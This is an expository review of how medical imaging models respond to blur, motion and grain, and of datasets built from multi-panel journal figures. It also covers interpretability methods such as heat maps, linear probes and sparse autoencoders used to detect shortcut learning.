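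The newest commercial models in these tests date from 2025. Their successors may well be more accurate on degraded images, so the individual scores will become outdated sooner than the differences between tasks.

Overall accuracy can also rise while a model misses more cancers. Researchers who added grain to images from BUSI, the breast ultrasound dataset, found that networks retrained on equally grainy images regained much of their accuracy. At the most severe level of one type of grain, a small network's accuracy rose from about 46% to 72%. But both networks in that experiment detected a smaller share of the malignant lesions after retraining than before.

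Mild blur may do little harm to a model with a simpler task. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* describes a detector of breast lesions on ultrasound, trained only on clean images. In tests on degraded images, its mean average precision fell by at most 1.47%, under a Gaussian blur over 7 by 7 pixels. Such a blur preserves a lesion's position and rough extent, which the detector needs to draw a box around it, but may remove the fine edge detail that helps distinguish cancer from a benign lump.

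Real motion can reduce a model's accuracy more than the average effect of simulated motion suggests. Krag and colleagues ran a commercial stroke tool, Apollo, on their 775 scans. Its accuracy for bleeding in the brain was 88% on scans without motion and 67% on scans with it, while the accuracy of the radiologists' reports fell from nearly 100% to 93%. Most of this drop in the tool's accuracy came from false alarms, which rose from 12% to 33% of the patients who had no bleeding. Its accuracy for ischaemic stroke fell from 89% to 84%, a difference that chance could explain. However, the scans with and without motion came from different patients, and patients who move tend to be older, so age-related changes in the brain may account for some of the false alarms.

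### Answers that survive without the image

A model can score well on degraded images because it still finds the evidence or because it can answer without the image. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tried to distinguish these explanations by following individual cases. They increased the width of the blur on each image in steps, ending with a completely black image, and separately did the same with grain. At every step, the model could choose "I don't know".

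The experiments began with three models, but only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images to be useful. LLaVA-Med was almost never confident, and Ovis declined nearly every question in two of the three datasets. As the images were degraded step by step, MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers dropped to what a model would achieve by always giving the most common answer in the sample. At that step, MedGemma still gave an answer instead of "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of degradation.

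The wording of the question explained part of this. Hao and Floresca measured how much the question alone, without any image, helped the model answer yes-or-no radiology questions correctly. MedGemma was more likely to keep answering at the critical step when the question helped more, although the relationship was modest (AUC of 0.65 to 0.67). They point out that continuing to answer does not prove that the answer lacks support, because the critical step describes the whole group and some images may still have shown enough.

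This complicates the comparison between Gemini and MedGemma in the benchmark by Cui and colleagues. A small loss under blur is reassuring only if the model was using the image. Liu and colleagues addressed this beforehand by having radiologists discard questions that anyone could answer from the text alone. They removed about 8% of their pairs, either for this reason or because the degradation had destroyed the evidence. But radiologists may miss patterns in the wording that a model can use.

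### Models as judges of image quality

A model that recognised a poor image could prompt a repeat, or help developers reject poor images automatically. Cheng and colleagues tested this ability with images too distorted for a reliable diagnosis. On average, the models flagged 19% of these MRI scans, 13% of the retinal scans and 12% of the chest X-rays.

The averages combine very different results. Of the MRI scans with severe motion, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83%, its October update 63% and GPT-4o 23%. Detection also depended on the instructions. In one MRI comparison, the October version flagged 63% of bad images when it could answer freely and 5% when it had to reply with a category such as "normal" or "diseased". A hospital that asks for a one-word answer may therefore not be told that an image is bad.

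Other researchers ask models to rate image quality directly. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 open models, including versions of MedGemma, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, score medical images from 1 to 5 before and after degradation. Pixelation lowered the scores most, by 21% on average, and a change in brightness hardly affected them (0.8%). This makes sense because pixelation destroys fine detail that a uniform change in brightness leaves intact.

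Two versions of InternVL made the opposite mistake, rating mammograms about 31% higher after the researchers had scattered random black and white pixels over them. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the specks resembled calcifications, the tiny bright deposits that radiologists look for. The models also disagreed about clean images, with average ratings ranging from 1.5 to 4.0, so a rating of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it.

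The models rated the same image differently depending on what they were told about its source. Telling them it came from a world-class institution raised the average score by 17%, and telling them it came from an old device lowered it by 15%. Both versions of MedGemma lowered their scores by almost 38% for the old device. Real patient records often name the hospital and the scanner, so a model with access to them could underrate good images from poorly equipped clinics.

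*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) introduces MedQ-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can perceive and describe faults in medical images. It includes faults that arose in practice and others produced by algorithms. Ouaari and colleagues summarise the models' ability as preliminary, with room for improvement. A description is easier to check than a numerical score, because a person can look for the streak or smear that the model mentioned.

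### Passing a blur test while relying on blur

Benchmarks that add blur measure how much evidence a model loses when every image is blurred. Zhang and colleagues asked a different question. A blur shortcut depends on diseased and healthy images differing in sharpness, and adding the same blur to all of them can leave that difference in place.

Blurring an image twice, with Gaussian kernels of widths a and b, has the same effect as blurring it once with width √(a² + b²). If every healthy image in a collection has a natural blur of 1 pixel and every diseased image a blur of 2 pixels, a model that measures only blur has an AUC of 1.0. If a benchmark then adds a blur of 3 pixels to every image, the healthy images end up at 3.2 pixels and the diseased ones at 3.6. Every diseased image is still blurrier than every healthy one, so the AUC is still 1.0, and the model looks perfectly robust even though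 it doesn't use the anatomy.

The same model's accuracy would fall, however, if it called an image diseased whenever blur exceeded 1.5 pixels. It would now call every image diseased and be right 50% of the time in a balanced test. Researchers might conclude that blur had hidden the signs of disease, although the model never used them. So neither a stable score nor a falling one shows whether a model relies on sharpness.

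The direction of the change is more informative. If blurring healthy images consistently raises a model's disease score, the model may treat blur as a sign of disease. The false alarms of the stroke tool and of the Claude models on chest X-rays fit this pattern, though an artefact that happens to look like a lesion would also produce them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training three copies of a model, one on images where blur is linked to the disease label, one where it is linked to the healthy label and one where it is linked to neither. Blur that resembles a lesion would raise the disease score in all three copies, while the effect of a learned shortcut would depend on which label was linked to blur in training.

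Testing how real movement affects a model requires real paired scans. *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset* presents clean and motion-corrupted brain MRI scans of the same people. Because each person's brain is the same in both scans, a model whose disease score rises consistently on the corrupted ones is responding to the movement.

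## Experiments on multi-panel figures

A program that collects figures from medical journals can store each figure as one training image or split it into its panels. Several teams have compared models trained both ways. Their results are harder to interpret than those for lettering or blur, because splitting a figure usually also changes the text attached to each image.

### From article to training pair

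Most of these collections come from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A program extracts each figure and pairs it with its caption, so nobody has to label the images. BIOMEDICA, released in 2025, contains about 24 million pairs and does not split figures into panels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MedPMC* that 61% of BIOMEDICA's images have several panels. In *MedICaT* (2020), a smaller collection, the share is about 75%.

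Developers usually train on such pairs by contrastive pre-training. One network converts an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and a second network does the same for a caption. The training program takes a batch of N pairs and computes a similarity score between every image and every caption. For image i, the loss is

−ln( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ), with s_ij = v_i·t_j / τ,

where v_i is the vector for image i, t_j is the vector for caption j, both have length 1, and τ is a small number that controls how much differences in similarity count. This is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, with the N captions in the batch as the possible answers. The program also computes the reverse loss, in which each caption has to find its image, and averages the two.

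Suppose a batch has four pairs, τ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other three. The model gives the right caption a probability of 0.48, and the loss is 0.74. If training moves the image towards its own caption and away from the others, so that the similarities become 0.50 and 0.10, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

The trained model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer writes one sentence for each possible answer, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", and the model chooses the sentence closest to the image. In retrieval, another common test, the model ranks a large set of captions for each image. Recall@K is the share of images whose correct caption is among the top K.

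### One caption for four panels

A figure might have this caption: "Kidney tumour in a 58-year-old woman. (A) CT shows a mass in the left kidney. (B) MRI shows the mass extending into the renal vein. (C) Microscopy shows clear cells. (D) CT one year after surgery shows no tumour." Each lettered statement is true of only one panel, so three of the four are false of any single panel.

If the program keeps the figure whole, the caption is accurate, but two problems remain. The first is that each panel becomes small. Many image networks take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so each panel of a two-by-two grid gets 112 by 112, a quarter of the pixels. In a panel showing a chest radiograph 35 cm wide, each pixel would cover 3.1 mm of the patient instead of 1.6 mm. Kim and colleagues found an average of 9.2 panels in their multi-panel figures, and in a three-by-three grid each pixel would cover about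 4.7 mm.

The other problem is that the loss only requires the model to distinguish this figure from the others in the batch. The stained cells in panel C may be enough for that, and then the model gains little by learning what a kidney mass looks like on CT.

Splitting the figure into panels solves the size problem, but the caption has to be split too. If each panel keeps the full caption, the mismatch between image and text gets worse. Training would then teach the model to associate panel D, a scan without a tumour, with the words "a mass in the left kidney".

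### Taking a figure apart

Kim and colleagues applied a five-step process to the 5.1 million open-access articles whose licences allow reuse. They scored most steps by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when both are perfect.

1. **Screening.** A language model uses the caption and the sentences that mention the figure to discard figures that are probably not medical, before downloading any images. Its F1 was 93.2, compared with 61.7 for a keyword search.
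2. **Finding multi-panel figures.** An image classifier separates them from single images (F1 of 96.5). It found 3.1 million.
3. **Detecting the panels.** An object detector draws a box around each panel, with a mean average precision of 89.8%. This step produced 29 million panels.
4. **Splitting and matching the caption.** A vision-language model receives the figure, the panels and the full caption, and writes one subcaption for each panel in order (F1 of 81.4). The team discarded cases where the number of subcaptions did not match the number of panels, which left 12.5 million pairs.
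5. **Removing non-medical pictures.** A classifier discards charts and diagrams that shared a figure with a scan (F1 of 96.5), leaving 7.3 million pairs.

Only a quarter of the panels were kept. The cases discarded in the fourth step were typically figures with many panels or unclear boundaries, so the final collection favours simpler layouts.

Caption splitting is the weakest step, and researchers do not agree on what a subcaption should contain. *MedicalNarratives* (2025) describes a method that splits the caption at the panel labels, removes the labels, and copies any text about the whole figure into every subcaption. *MedICaT* excludes text that describes all the panels from its definition of a subcaption. In the kidney example, copying the shared text gives the model the useful information that panel A comes from a patient with a kidney tumour, but it also attaches "kidney tumour" to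 panel D.

Matching panels to caption text is difficult when the caption identifies panels by position, such as "left" and "right", instead of by letter. *PhenoLIP* (2026) draws a numbered box around each panel and uses a vision-language model to match each box to its part of the caption. The prompt includes an instruction not to confuse the new numbers with the letters already printed on the figure.

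*FigEx2* (2026) combines the tasks by detecting the panels and generating a caption for each. Its detection score, averaged over loose and strict overlap requirements, was 0.35 on medical figures from MedICaT and 0.74 on a set of bioscience figures. A further training stage raised the medical score only to 0.36. The captions it generated for medical figures also shared few specific terms with the reference captions (an F1 of 13 after the last stage). Writing a new caption for a medical panel therefore seems much less reliable than dividing up the original caption.

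Finding a panel's exact edges is harder than finding the panel. The detector in *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* scored 0.91 when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 50%, and 0.46 when the overlap had to reach 90%. Its typical mistakes included cropping the dark area at the top of eye scans, cutting off text at panel edges, dividing figures without panel letters in the wrong places, and splitting one image in two along a guide line.

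### Whole figures against panels at equal numbers

To test whether separating figures into panels helps, researchers run an ablation, training one model on panels and another on whole figures. In radiology, the ablation that comes closest to isolating the effect of separation is in *Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data* by Baghbanzadeh, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025). Their dataset, Open-PMC, has 2.2 million image-text pairs. For the ablation, they put the panels back into their original figures, which gave 792,000 pairs, and randomly drew the same number of panels for comparison.

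*Open-PMC-18M* (Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues, 2025), by a related team, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It trained one model on 6 million whole figures from BIOMEDICA and another on 18 million panels cut from them. Both studies used the same five zero-shot radiology tests, so the table shows their F1 scores side by side.

| Test | 792,000 whole figures | 792,000 panels | 6 million whole figures | 18 million panels |
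|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 63.6 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Breast ultrasound | 48.1 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 50.4 |
| Organs on abdominal CT (average of three tests) | 19.4 | 22.5 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Average of all five tests | 33.9 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 36.7 |

In the equal-sized comparison, panels did better on all five tests, by between 1.3 and 10 points. However, the paper gives a single score for each test without a margin of error, and the breast ultrasound set has only 780 images. The team had also filtered charts out of the panels, while the whole figures could still contain them, and panels with readable labels had their own subcaptions. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of cutting the image, splitting the text and removing charts.

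The larger comparison is less well controlled. Both models went through their data 64 times, so the model trained on panels processed about three times as many examples. It did clearly better on pneumonia and breast ultrasound but worse on all three CT tests. The worse CT results may be because each panel in Open-PMC-18M keeps the full caption of its original figure, the same mismatch as in the kidney example. However, the two collections were also built with different detectors and filters.

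The detector for Open-PMC-18M was trained on 500,000 artificial figures. A program chose a grid, margins and a labelling style for each figure, then filled the grid with single images from public collections of X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and charts. Because the program placed every panel, the correct boxes were known without human annotation. The detector's mean average precision was 98.6% on new artificial figures but 36.9% on real ones from ImageCLEF, a public competition. An earlier detector, trained on about 2,000 hand-annotated figures, scored 28.2% on the real ones. The artificial figures helped, but many real layouts evidently differ from those the program generated.

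Using panels instead of whole figures improved retrieval little. Average Recall@200 over chest X-rays, microscopy and eye images was 21.6% for panels and 21.2% for whole figures. On chest X-rays, whole figures did better in both directions (25.0% against 22.6% for finding the report, and 25.7% against 23.9% for finding the image). Baghbanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that gains were smaller in radiology than in microscopy and photography.

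### The effect of richer text

The same Open-PMC study separately tested the effect of adding a summary to each caption. A language model wrote the summaries from the article's text about the figure. With the summaries, average Recall@200 rose from 0.160 to 0.162. Recall rose slightly for chest X-rays and more for eye images, but fell for microscopy.

The paper's tables give inconsistent scores for this model. In the main comparison, it scores 0.166 and 0.162 on microscopy and averages 0.170, narrowly beating BiomedCLIP (0.168), a model trained on 15 million whole figures. In the ablation, those two microscopy scores belong to the model without summaries, and the full model scores 0.147 and 0.139. If the ablation is right, the full model averages 0.162, below BiomedCLIP. A later thesis on the same data, *Multimodal Representation Learning in Medical Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), concludes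 that panels and enriched captions both substantially improve results. The published ablations support this for panels in zero-shot classification, but only weakly for the captions.

### MedPMC and the effect of filtering

Kim and colleagues report a larger gain, but it comes from several changes at once. They trained a model on their 11 million pairs, using the same architecture, starting weights and settings as BMC-CLIP, the model built on BIOMEDICA. Across 26 zero-shot tests in 11 specialties, its average AUC was 7.1 percentage points higher than BMC-CLIP's (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 8.0), although it was trained on fewer than half as many pairs.

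This design shows that the new collection is better for these tests, but not which property makes it better. The collection has fewer non-medical images, includes panels with their own subcaptions, and retains 3.1 million whole figures. Only three of the 26 tests use radiology images.

The filtering is probably part of the explanation. Five annotators, three of them with medical training, examined a sample of images from each collection and judged 95.3% of the MedPMC images and 19.7% of the BIOMEDICA images to be medically relevant. Charts and graphs made up 42% of the BIOMEDICA sample. The annotators looked only at single images and separated panels, because a figure with both a scan and a chart has no single category. The comparison therefore measures how well the filter works but does not cover the 61% of BIOMEDICA images that have several panels.

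The team also replaced the image network in LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, with their own. Accuracy on one large set of medical questions rose by 16.9 points. The largest gain was in recognising image type, where accuracy went from 46.9% to 75.2%. A network trained on figures that mix CT, microscopy and charts might well be poor at this, but the experiment does not show whether the cutting or the filtering was responsible for the gains.

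### Training on figures and panels together

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BioLoom*, compared whole figures, panels and a mixture of the two, using 25 million pairs for each. The table shows zero-shot classification accuracy across ten biomedical fields, where guessing scores about 24%, and Recall@1 for matching figures with short captions.

| Training images | Zero-shot accuracy | Recall@1 |
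|---|---|---|
| Whole figures only | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Panels only | 40.2% | 31.1% |
| Both | 49.4% | 47.7% |

The mixture performed best by a wide margin, which suggests that models learn different things from whole figures and from their panels. The advantage of panels over whole figures is less certain because the text also differed. Whole figures came with their journal captions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote new text for each panel from the picture, the caption and the article. The retrieval test consists of whole figures, which should have favored the model trained on them, yet it scored half as high as the model trained on panels. The test's short visual captions are probably more similar to the AI-written descriptions than to journal captions. The collection also contains only about 7.6 million multi-panel whole figures, so the whole-figure model cannot have been trained on 25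 million different examples from it.

Yang and colleagues also used the relationships between panels. In ordinary contrastive training, every caption in the batch except the panel's own counts as wrong, including the caption of a neighbouring panel. They stopped penalising the model for matching a panel with text from the same article, and gave it a small reward for matching text from the same figure. Recall@1 rose from 49.7% to 57.1% and zero-shot accuracy from 51.6% to 52.9%.

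In these tests, the final filtering step worked best when it kept only the charts that shared a figure with a biomedical image, which gave a zero-shot accuracy of 49.4%. Removing every chart lowered accuracy to 47.6%, and adding figures made up entirely of charts lowered it to 44.6%.

### Layout and arrows as a guide

Panel2Patch, the method in *From Panel to Pixel*, uses panel letters and overlaid markers, which other teams treat as clutter, to match parts of a figure with caption text. A general vision-language model draws a box around each panel, reads the letter printed beside it and uses that letter to find the matching part of the caption. It then looks for arrows, circles and stars and pairs the region each one marks with the relevant phrase, using words such as "arrow" in the caption as a guide. To avoid invented regions, the program discards a box suggested by the caption unless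 it lies close to a marker. In a manual check of 2,000 images, the method separated the panels correctly in about 80% of multi-panel figures.

Training alternates between whole figures, panels and marked regions. One ablation compares this with training on a single kind of image, and the table shows how often the model ranked the right caption in its top five.

| Training images | Tested on single panels | Tested on whole figures |
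|---|---|---|
| Whole figures only | 5.5% | 21.5% |
| Panels only | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Alternating | 10.7% | 22.1% |

Each model trained on one kind of image did well on that kind and poorly on the other, which matters because hospital images usually arrive as single scans. The test pairs came from the training collection, so the scores don't measure how well the models would handle new images.

The marked regions added less. When matching a boxed region with its phrase, the model ranked the right phrase among its first five choices in 17.7% of cases after training on panels alone and 20.2% after training on all three kinds of image. These tests do not show whether the model came to depend on the arrows, which, like calipers, are missing from a scan that nobody has examined yet. Testing it on the same panels with and without arrows would show whether it did.

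Panel2Patch needed about 400,000 pairs, which the paper presents as an efficient use of data. But training started from the weights of BMC-CLIP, which had already been trained on BIOMEDICA, so the method still depends on a large collection. More data also helped in the BioLoom study, where all three main scores rose as the data increased from 1 million to 52.4 million pairs.

Yang and colleagues also tested the released models themselves, and their radiology results don't favour any one approach.

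| Model | Training images | Zero-shot accuracy in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | General images from the web | 64.9% |
| Panel2Patch | Figures, panels and marked regions | 63.3% |
| BMC-CLIP | Whole figures from BIOMEDICA | 60.9% |
| MedPMC-CLIP | Whole figures, single images and panels | 55.6% |

The model trained on MedPMC had higher average accuracy than BMC-CLIP across the ten fields (48.8% against 43.6%). In radiology, however, it did worse than BMC-CLIP, and a general model with no medical specialisation did better than both. Accuracy can reward a model for favouring the more common answer, so the AUC results from Kim and colleagues may be a fairer measure. Still, because the results disagree, a gain averaged over many specialties is weak evidence of a gain on X-rays and CT scans.

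### Whether layout acts as a shortcut

Most of these results are consistent with layout being noise. Putting several scans in one image shrinks each scan and pairs it with text that is mostly about the others, and models trained on such images tend to do worse on single scans. None of these teams tested whether a model uses the layout itself as a cue.

The number of panels in a figure could in principle act as a shortcut in contrastive pre-training. This training uses no disease labels, so a shortcut is anything that helps match an image with its caption without using the anatomy. A caption with parts (A) to (D), for example, usually belongs to a figure with four panels. Suppose a batch has 2,048 image-caption pairs that fall into eight equal groups by number of panels. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of ln 2,048, or 7.62. A model that only counts panels in the image and letters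 in the caption can narrow the choice to 256 captions, which lowers the loss to ln 256, or 5.55.

The Panel2Patch ablation is consistent with this explanation, since the model trained on whole figures did four times as well on whole figures as on single panels. But single panels also differ from whole figures in scale and accompanying text, which could explain the result equally well.

Paired edits could test whether panel layout affects a model's similarity score for a figure and its caption. Researchers could draw a white line through one panel of a four-panel figure so that it appears to have five, leave the caption unchanged, and see whether the score falls. Drawing the same line in the margin of a single-panel figure would control for the line itself. The program that built the artificial figures for Open-PMC-18M could also rearrange the same scans into different grids.

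Cutting figures into panels would remove the panel count as a cue but might leave the panel letters. If authors tend to put the pre-treatment scan in panel A and the post-treatment scan in panel B, the letter would help a model predict whether the disease is visible. Counting the letters left on diseased and healthy panels could show whether this happens. The known shortcut in COVID-19 images taken from publications involved letters and arrows, not the arrangement of the panels.

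## Evidence from inside trained models

An image network processes a radiograph in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it, and the last layer turns the result into a score. Anyone who has the trained network can read these numbers, and researchers use them in three ways to look for artefacts. A heat map traces the score back to the pixels. A linear probe is a small classifier attached to an intermediate layer to find out what information that layer holds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's activations into separate features, which people can try to name.

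### What heat maps leave out

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to make a heat map, starts from the model's score and divides it among the activations of the last layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each share among the activations one layer down, and so on until every pixel has a share.

The result shows which part of an image matters to the model but not why, as the COVID-19 heat maps showed. It also works poorly for blur and brightness. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that it is difficult to assign "the overall brightness of an image" to a particular set of pixels.

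People tend to inspect heat maps one at a time and may notice mainly the cues they already suspect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces OSCAR, a method that turns heat maps into a statistical test. It compares the model under examination with two others, one trained to detect the same disease on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut. OSCAR divides each heat map into regions, ranks them by average importance and combines the ranks over all test images. If the examined model relies on the shortcut, its ranking should resemble the shortcut model's more closely than the disease alone would explain.

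A partial correlation can measure this. Suppose the examined model's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the shortcut model's and at 0.7 with the balanced model's, and those two correlate with each other at 0.5. The correlation left after allowing for the balanced model is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.40.

In OSCAR's tests on chest X-rays and brain MRI, the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex, and the correlations tracked how closely the training data linked sex to the disease. The method could also test for portable machines or lettering styles if a dataset recorded them. However, two models can depend on the same region for different reasons. A model for fluid around the lungs might rank the lower chest highly because fluid collects there, while a model for sex might do so because breast tissue overlies it.

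In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for finding shortcuts on ones they had planted. They brightened some of the CheXpert radiographs that showed an enlarged heart, added a timestamp to some endoscopy images of disease, and trained networks on the altered data. One method groups images by the importance scores used to make their heat maps, in the hope that images sharing a shortcut will form their own cluster. Another groups the network's internal units and looks for outliers. The first easily found the brightened radiographs, but the second did not show them clearly.

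A search for outliers could also miss the timestamp. When a network relies on an artefact for most images of a class, the outliers may be the images it classifies properly. Pahde and colleagues stress that an unusual cluster may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease, so an expert still has to look at the images.

### Probes at different depths

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers train the weights to predict a label without changing the network. They can measure the probe's confidence as the distance between its probability and 0.5, so confidence ranges from 0 to 0.5.

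In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh attached probes to networks trained on images with planted artefacts. The shortcut emerged in early layers when the artefact was noise spread over the whole image, and in later layers when it was a small red square, whether the square stayed in one place or moved around.

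This order makes sense because a unit in an early layer responds to only a few neighbouring pixels, which is enough to detect grain but not to recognise a letter. Blur should therefore be detectable in early layers too, although this experiment did not include it. Pahde and colleagues found a similar pattern for a real object. They could pick out pacemakers from the activations of layers near the end of a network, but not from earlier ones.

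The depth at which a probe first detects a letter also depends partly on the probe itself, which averages each activation over the whole image before classifying. For a 224 by 224 pixel input, the networks in these studies typically have a grid of 56 by 56 positions in their first blocks and 7 by 7 in their last. A letter 16 pixels wide and tall covers about 0.5% of the early grid and 2% of the final one, so averaging may dilute it enough for an early probe to miss it, even if some units already respond to it.

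### Drains, scanners and the letter R

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns with real artefacts, which are more complex than planted squares. MedCLIP is a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and its image network is a ResNet-50 with 16 blocks. They attached a probe after each block and another to the final output, then trained all 17 probes once for each of the three tasks in the table. The AUCs are those of the final probe.

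| Task and collection | Positive test images | AUC, all images | AUC by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH | 2,665 of 25,596 | 0.839 | 0.840 with a drain, 0.812 without |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | 1,866 of 21,770 | 0.905 | 0.917 on Imaging Dynamics machines, 0.893 on Philips |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 82 of 21,770 | 0.875 | 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics machines, 0.801 on Philips |

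On the NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign that the network used a localised shortcut, the chest drain. But confidence rose for pneumothorax patients both with and without drains, and a collapsed lung is also a local sign that a network might recognise only in its later layers. The better evidence for this shortcut is that, among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The difference in AUC is also small. The same paper cites an earlier network trained on NIH images that scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

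The enlarged-heart probes showed no pattern resembling a shortcut. For pneumothorax on PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block, as it had for planted noise. The probes may have detected the X-ray machine from its characteristic noise. However, the Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R" marker in the corner, which is a local cue, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the curves which of the two cues the probes used.

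The jump may also have a simpler cause. Only 0.4% of the PadChest training images showed pneumothorax. A probe that ignored the image and gave every patient a probability of 0.004 would have a confidence of 0.496, close to the maximum. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of positive cases strongly affects these curves. The third and thirteenth blocks are also close to points where ResNet-50 switches to a coarser grid with more activations per position, which gives a probe more features to use whether or not there is a shortcut.

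The AUCs are better evidence that the machine mattered. The PadChest pneumothorax AUC is higher for all images (0.875) than for either machine alone, as happened when Zech's team pooled two hospitals. Philips machines took 78 of the 82 positive test images but only about half of the negative ones. By the formula for a single marker, recognising only the machine would give an AUC of 0.73. The published figures also imply that the final probe ranked a Philips patient with pneumothorax above an Imaging Dynamics patient without it at least 94% of the time. When both patients were imaged on Philips machines, the figure was 80%.

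So the probe very probably gave lower scores to images from Imaging Dynamics machines. It could have distinguished them by noise, by the "R" or by signs that their patients were healthier. Covering the "R" on the test images and rerunning the probes would test whether they relied on the letter.

All three sets of final probes were also poorly calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease. The PadChest pneumothorax probe, which had the fewest positive cases, was the worst calibrated.

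### Errors that only inspection found

Pedersen and colleagues also inspected some of the images by eye. One NIH file was a plain grey rectangle, and one PadChest image filed as a chest X-ray showed a skull but was labelled with lung diseases. The NIH dataset had impossible or wrongly entered patient ages, and PadChest had duplicate images and patients recorded with conflicting sexes.

The drain labels had a more direct effect on the results. People had marked drains only on the NIH images with pneumothorax. The team labeled the rest with a network trained on those annotations, and so only on pneumothorax patients. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined, three were labeled "no drain" but showed a small drain near an upper corner. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. But if the probe relies on drains, a missed drain puts an image that looks to it like a pneumothorax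 among the negatives without drains, which lowers that subgroup's AUC and exaggerates the gap.

Activations can help find labelling mistakes. Pahde and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise pacemakers from a network's activations, then ranked the CheXpert images by its score. The highest-scoring images without a pacemaker label contained pacemakers that the original annotation had missed.

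### Information that a model holds but does not use

A successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with haze in the lungs and one that rises when the image has a letter R, and the model's score is twice the first plus zero times the second. A probe could detect the letter perfectly, yet covering the letter would not change the score.

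Even an untrained network's activations contain usable information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) included a network with random weights as a control. Classifiers built on its activations recognised anatomy with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for two trained networks. MedCLIP's weights were also fixed while the probes learned from NIH and PadChest labels. If a probe depends on drains, MedCLIP must represent drains in some form, but the probe may have learned that dependence in its own training.

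Visual Concept Ranking, the method of Janizek and colleagues, tries to measure use as well as presence. First, a separate vision-language model scores how well each word in a long list matches each image. For each word, a regression then finds the direction in the examined model's activations that best predicts those scores. Finally, the program calculates how much the model's answer would change after a small step in that direction,

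change in answer ≈ step size × (∇S · v),

where S is the log-probability of the answer, ∇S is its gradient with respect to the activations and v is the direction for the word. In the example above, the result is 2 for haze and 0 for the letter.

Researchers used about 10,000 words to examine how OpenFlamingo-4B, a general vision-language model, sorted 400 CheXpert radiographs into normal and abnormal. "Wiring" was among the words that pushed the model most strongly towards "abnormal". The images that best matched the word showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices, whose presence indicates that a doctor already considered the patient ill.

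To validate the method, the researchers trained models on drawings of simple shapes with known shortcuts and compared the scores with the effect of actually adding or removing each feature. They agreed for six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, but not for left and right or top and bottom. This is a serious gap for radiographs, where position helps distinguish one hospital's marker from another's. In a harder test, a feature that was linked to one answer in training was linked to the opposite answer in the test images. The method identified the feature's true effect in 92% of runs, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with the model's answers.

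The names also need checking. On skin photographs, "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding) referred to the ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The team confirmed this by drawing purple dots on artificial skin images. The dots raised the predicted probability of cancer in the settings where the method had predicted an effect. The team ran no such experiment on the radiographs, so "wiring" remains a well-supported hypothesis that could be tested by erasing the leads.

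### Splitting activations into features

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, because a network represents more concepts than it has activations in a layer. A sparse autoencoder spreads the activations over a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active for any image. For activations x, it computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, h is the list of features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

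‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ.

The penalty sets most features to zero. Researchers name each remaining feature by looking at the images or text that activate it most.

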